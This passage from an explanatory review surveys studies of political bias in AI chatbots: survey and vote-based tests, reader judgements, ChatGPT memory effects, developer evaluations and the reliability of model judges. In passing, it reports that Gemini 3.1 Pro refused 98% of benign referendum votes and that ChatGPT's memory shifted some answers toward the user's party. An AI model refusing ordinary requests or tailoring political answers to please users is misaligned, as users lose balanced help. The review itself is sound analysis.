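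The models looked much less moderate when they answered 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, every model was on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo, one of the most conservative models in the congressional test, was one of the most liberal in this one, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the test. Most answers stayed the same when the researchers rephrased or removed the instruction to act as a voter.

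A model can end up in the middle of the congressional scale because it votes inconsistently as well as because it is moderate. The description of a bill often gives little sign of which party supports it. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each vote +1 if it matched the Republicans' usual vote and −1 if it matched the Democrats', and calculated the variance. If a model sides with one party in a share p of the votes, the variance is

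4p(1 − p),

which reaches 1 when the split is even. The median was 0.66 for the bills and 0.99 for a similar test on Supreme Court cases. The researchers describe the models as "essentially split 50/50", which fits the court cases (about 55 to 45). For the bills, 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. The typical model's votes therefore followed party lines more than that description suggests, although the variance doesn't show which party it sided with.

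### What readers think

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers and judge their slant. They made 180,126 judgements in total. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

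The Democrats' judgements are more informative. If people judge slant relative to their own views, a moderately liberal answer should look neutral to a Democrat, so when Democrats call an answer left-leaning, their own politics are unlikely to be the reason. Törnberg's study of senators' tweets had no similar safeguard against the influence of raters' own politics.

An answer that readers see as slanted is not necessarily wrong. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the death penalty should be abolished, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this as left-leaning, but no fact could show whether the answer was right. Hall acknowledges that a correct answer to a factual question may also look slanted to some readers. The researchers reduced the perceived slant simply by telling the models to take a neutral stance, and readers trusted those answers more.

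### ChatGPT with and without its memory

Everyone in that survey judged answers from the same collection, but ChatGPT can adapt an answer to the person who asks. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton measured this in its audit of users' own accounts, where only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate. Each participant sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

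ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers had to subtract this ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting.

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The change came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

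An average change of 0.1 points may include a few much larger changes. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices, memory moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, toward the user's party but only as far as the middle.

Democrats and Republicans shift the answers in opposite directions, so this effect is not itself a political leaning, but it can distort measurements of one. ChatGPT would look slightly further left in a study whose volunteers were mostly Democrats than in one whose volunteers were mostly Republicans.

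### One set of models, two Swiss tests

GLM 5 Turbo's move from one end of the field to the other suggests that the measured leaning depends on the test. Barmettler (2026) studied this directly in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, using two tests from Swiss politics. One was Smartvote, a questionnaire that candidates fill in before elections so that voters can compare their views with the candidates'. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house. All 66 models were in the centre-left, and they generally agreed most with the parties of the left and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

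The other test used 48 real referendums held between 2021 and 2026. It gave nine leading models the summary from the official voters' booklet and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so the main comparison covers the other eight. On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre, a moderate party. In the referendums, they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict how far left or right it voted.

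Barmettler concludes that models are more cautious about real decisions than about abstract statements. Part of the change could come from the format, since the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums two. Another possible cause is that the models memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, including nearly all the close ones, which looks more like recall than an assessment of the proposals. A model that has memorised the results will seem close to the parties that are usually on the winning side, which in Swiss referendums tend to be those of the centre. Repeating the test with referendums held after the models' training ended would show how much of the centrism remains.

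Grok 4.20 shows a different problem, the response bias described earlier for party labels. It voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals. Of the 40 referendums where the two sides were clear, a yes was the progressive vote in 23 and the conservative vote in 17. A model that always answered no would therefore side with the conservatives 23 times and with the progressives 17 times. It would look slightly right-wing even though its votes didn't depend on the politics of the proposals.

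Tests based on real votes sometimes place models left of centre. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary proposals. They place the models in the centre-left in all three countries, far from the right-wing parties. The models were small or older ones, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini. The Dutch result is also milder than "centre-left" suggests. On economic policy, the models scored between about 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), so some were at or to the right of the midpoint.

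### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics with five versions of each question, from an angry liberal wording to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). An answer scores higher if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers the sides unequally, or refuses without a good reason.

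The worst-case scores of two older models, GPT-4o and o3, were 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers were less balanced after angry liberal prompts than after angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that figure covers all conversations, most of which aren't about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, refers to this test but gives no newer scores.

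Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines equal treatment as responding to opposing viewpoints with the same depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A model scores poorly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposite one. Anthropic tested its own and competitors' models in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

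Neither test measures which side a model picks when forced to choose. A model could write equally good speeches for both candidates in every race, get a perfect score for equal treatment, and still name the Democrat whenever it had to give a single name.

*The Washington Post* ran its own test, which Kevin Schaul described in June 2026 in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, and got very different results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a reply to the article, argues that tests that make models agree or disagree with short statements bring out tendencies that a model can compensate for in a realistic conversation. If GPT's longer answers do add the other side's arguments, that would reconcile the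 *Post*'s figure with OpenAI's low scores. The argument would also mean that forced party labels, which leave no room for qualification, reveal more of a model's first tendency than its ordinary answers do.

### When one model judges another

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models as graders. A grader with the same lean as the model it grades may rate that lean as neutral. Hall makes this objection in *AI's Political Architecture* and adds that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of the American public. Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude disagreed about some pairs of answers, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether both sides got equally good arguments and evidence.

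Using several judges helps only if they are independent. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three other models then classified the new answers and ChatGPT's original ones as liberal, conservative or neutral. These judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which all had models in the comparison, although the paper describes the judges as coming from companies that had none.

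The judges also agreed only weakly, with an average kappa of 0.38. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges each call 75% of answers neutral, 19% liberal and 6% conservative. They would agree on 60% of answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 would mean they actually agree on about 75%. Much of that agreement would be about neutral answers, so the judges would be least reliable on the liberal and conservative answers, which matter most for measuring slant.

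A judge's own political lean matters more in some study designs than in others. The Princeton audit compared ChatGPT's answers with memory on and memory off, so a judge that rated every answer half a point too far to the right would not change the difference between them. The same error would bias an estimate of ChatGPT's overall slant. In Rozado's study, the judge, GPT-4o mini, probably leaned left itself. If it mistook left-wing recommendations for centrist ones, the true lean would be larger than he reported. Human judges avoid the circularity of using one language model to rate another, but Harrison notes that surveys as large as the Stanford one are too expensive to run regularly.

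### Where the results clash

The American studies mostly agree that tuned models lean left of centre, whether they count phrases, ask survey questions or show the models' answers to readers. They agree much less about which models lean most. Rozado ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most slanted of his 20 tuned models, while readers in the Stanford survey saw the least slant in Google's models. Google may have changed its training between the two sets of models, or the two methods may measure different things.

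The results for Grok are the hardest to reconcile:

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, four measures combined | Grok Beta | Second least slanted of 20, but still left of centre |
| Stanford survey, reported by Harrison | xAI's models in early 2025 | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Later round, in *AI’s Political Architecture* | Grok in summer 2025 | Most left-leaning |
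| Equal treatment, reported by Fortune | Grok 4 | 96%, near the top |
| Real users' questions, Aldahoul and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% liberal, 13.4% conservative |
| Swiss referendums, Barmettler | Grok 4.20 | "No" in 45 of 48 |
| Convovo's midterm recommendations | Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of choices between the parties |

Some of these results only seem to conflict, because a model can be further right than its competitors and still be left of the average voter. In the survey of voters' policy questions, Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were the most conservative on average, but every model in that test was on the Democratic side.

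The versions also differ, and xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's instructions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had noticeably changed in response to politics in Washington. But updates can't explain everything. The *Post* found in June 2026 that Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, only four months before Convovo found it choosing Republicans.

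The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference between tests. Grok 4.1 Fast leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems, so its average depends on how many questions a test has on each topic. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) found similar variation by topic in over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models stayed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed significantly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

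The results also depend on what counts as conservative. In the test with real users' questions, judges classified 59.4% of Grok's answers to prompts about alternative histories of Nazi Germany as conservative. I estimate from the published percentages that these make up roughly a third of all its conservative answers. A story in which Germany wins the war is probably weak evidence of Grok's view of American conservatism.

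Another difference is that Convovo's version of Grok could search the web, while the other tests in the table largely measured what the model writes without searching.

### Training text or later tuning

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) describes the causes of the models' liberal answers as unclear. A model could pick up a lean from its original training text or from later tuning. Comparing a base model with its tuned version helps separate these causes, because both versions learned from the same original text.

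Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey of policy questions to the base and tuned versions of three models from 2024: Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 2022 questions, the tuned versions scored around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the centre, and the base Llama was moderately to the left. Tuning had moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 questions, tuning also moved the models to the left, by between 1.6 and 3.0 points. In their mock election, Potter and colleagues also found more support for Biden in tuned models than in two of the three base models.

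But base models often answer incoherently, which can make them look more moderate than they are. Suppose a tuned model scores −2.75, and its base model has the same lean but answers half of the questions at random. If random answers average zero, the base model will score about −1.4. Rozado gives a similar warning about the mild scores of his base models.

Aldahoul and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking each question with the options in both orders. They excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. The other three base models usually gave the same answer in both orders, but they were much less politically consistent than the tuned versions, giving a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Tuning seems to have made the models both more liberal and more consistent, and the survey scores don't show how much of each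 shift came from consistency alone.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) similarly found that geopolitical bias appeared during tuning. It compared base and tuned versions of seven models from seven developers in the United States, France and China, using forced-choice questions in three languages. The language of the prompt could amplify the bias. Bias about countries may have a different origin from bias about American parties, but the same pattern across seven developers makes it less likely that Aldahoul and colleagues' three pairs were unusual.

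*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, which showed that political bias in a model's original training text carries over into later tasks. It also cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, in which training models to be truthful made the larger ones lean further left. If the second finding is right, tuning can create a lean even when the developer does not mean the examples or the tuning to be political.

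*The Hidden Bias* (2025) treats the similarity between models as evidence that their leaning comes from their training data, since different companies use much of the same text. But companies also tune their models in similar ways, sometimes on text written by each other's models, so tuning could also explain the similarity. Rozado's left-wing and right-wing models show that further training can move a model in either direction, but they don't establish what moved the ordinary models.

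Tuning seems to cause most of the visible lean in the open-weight models that researchers have compared. Models learn to write like either party from their original training text, and tuning makes one way of writing more common. *The Neutral Mask* finds that tuning leaves a model's internal partisan structure intact, which would fit this explanation. Outside researchers can't compare the base and tuned versions of closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, because the developers don't release the base versions.

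### Leaning and labelling errors

If political leaning caused errors in party labels, a model's answers to political questions should help predict its mistakes. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared models' positions on political tests with their errors on a related task, classifying the political bias of texts, and found no significant relationship. The study could have missed a weak relationship, and a text's bias is less clearly defined than a politician's party. Still, the result does not support the assumption that a left-leaning model will make left-leaning mistakes.

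In the study of congressional hearings, Gemma 3 27B appears to have labelled most questioners Republican. Yet Aldahoul and colleagues list a Gemma model of the same size among the most liberal in their survey, further left than the average strong Democrat. The labels alone might therefore have suggested a Republican leaning, the opposite of the survey result.

The direction of the skew is not evidence of a liberal lean if such a lean can explain both too many Democratic labels and too many Republican ones. It could explain the latter if, for example, Gemma attributes hostile questions to Republicans because it views them unfavourably. A better test would give the same tweets to the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, whose survey answers moved more than three points to the left with tuning. Researchers could then compare how each version's response bias changes with the prompt and the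 order of the party names. If tuning left the labels about as balanced as before, the shift in the model's survey answers would have had little effect on how it labels politicians.
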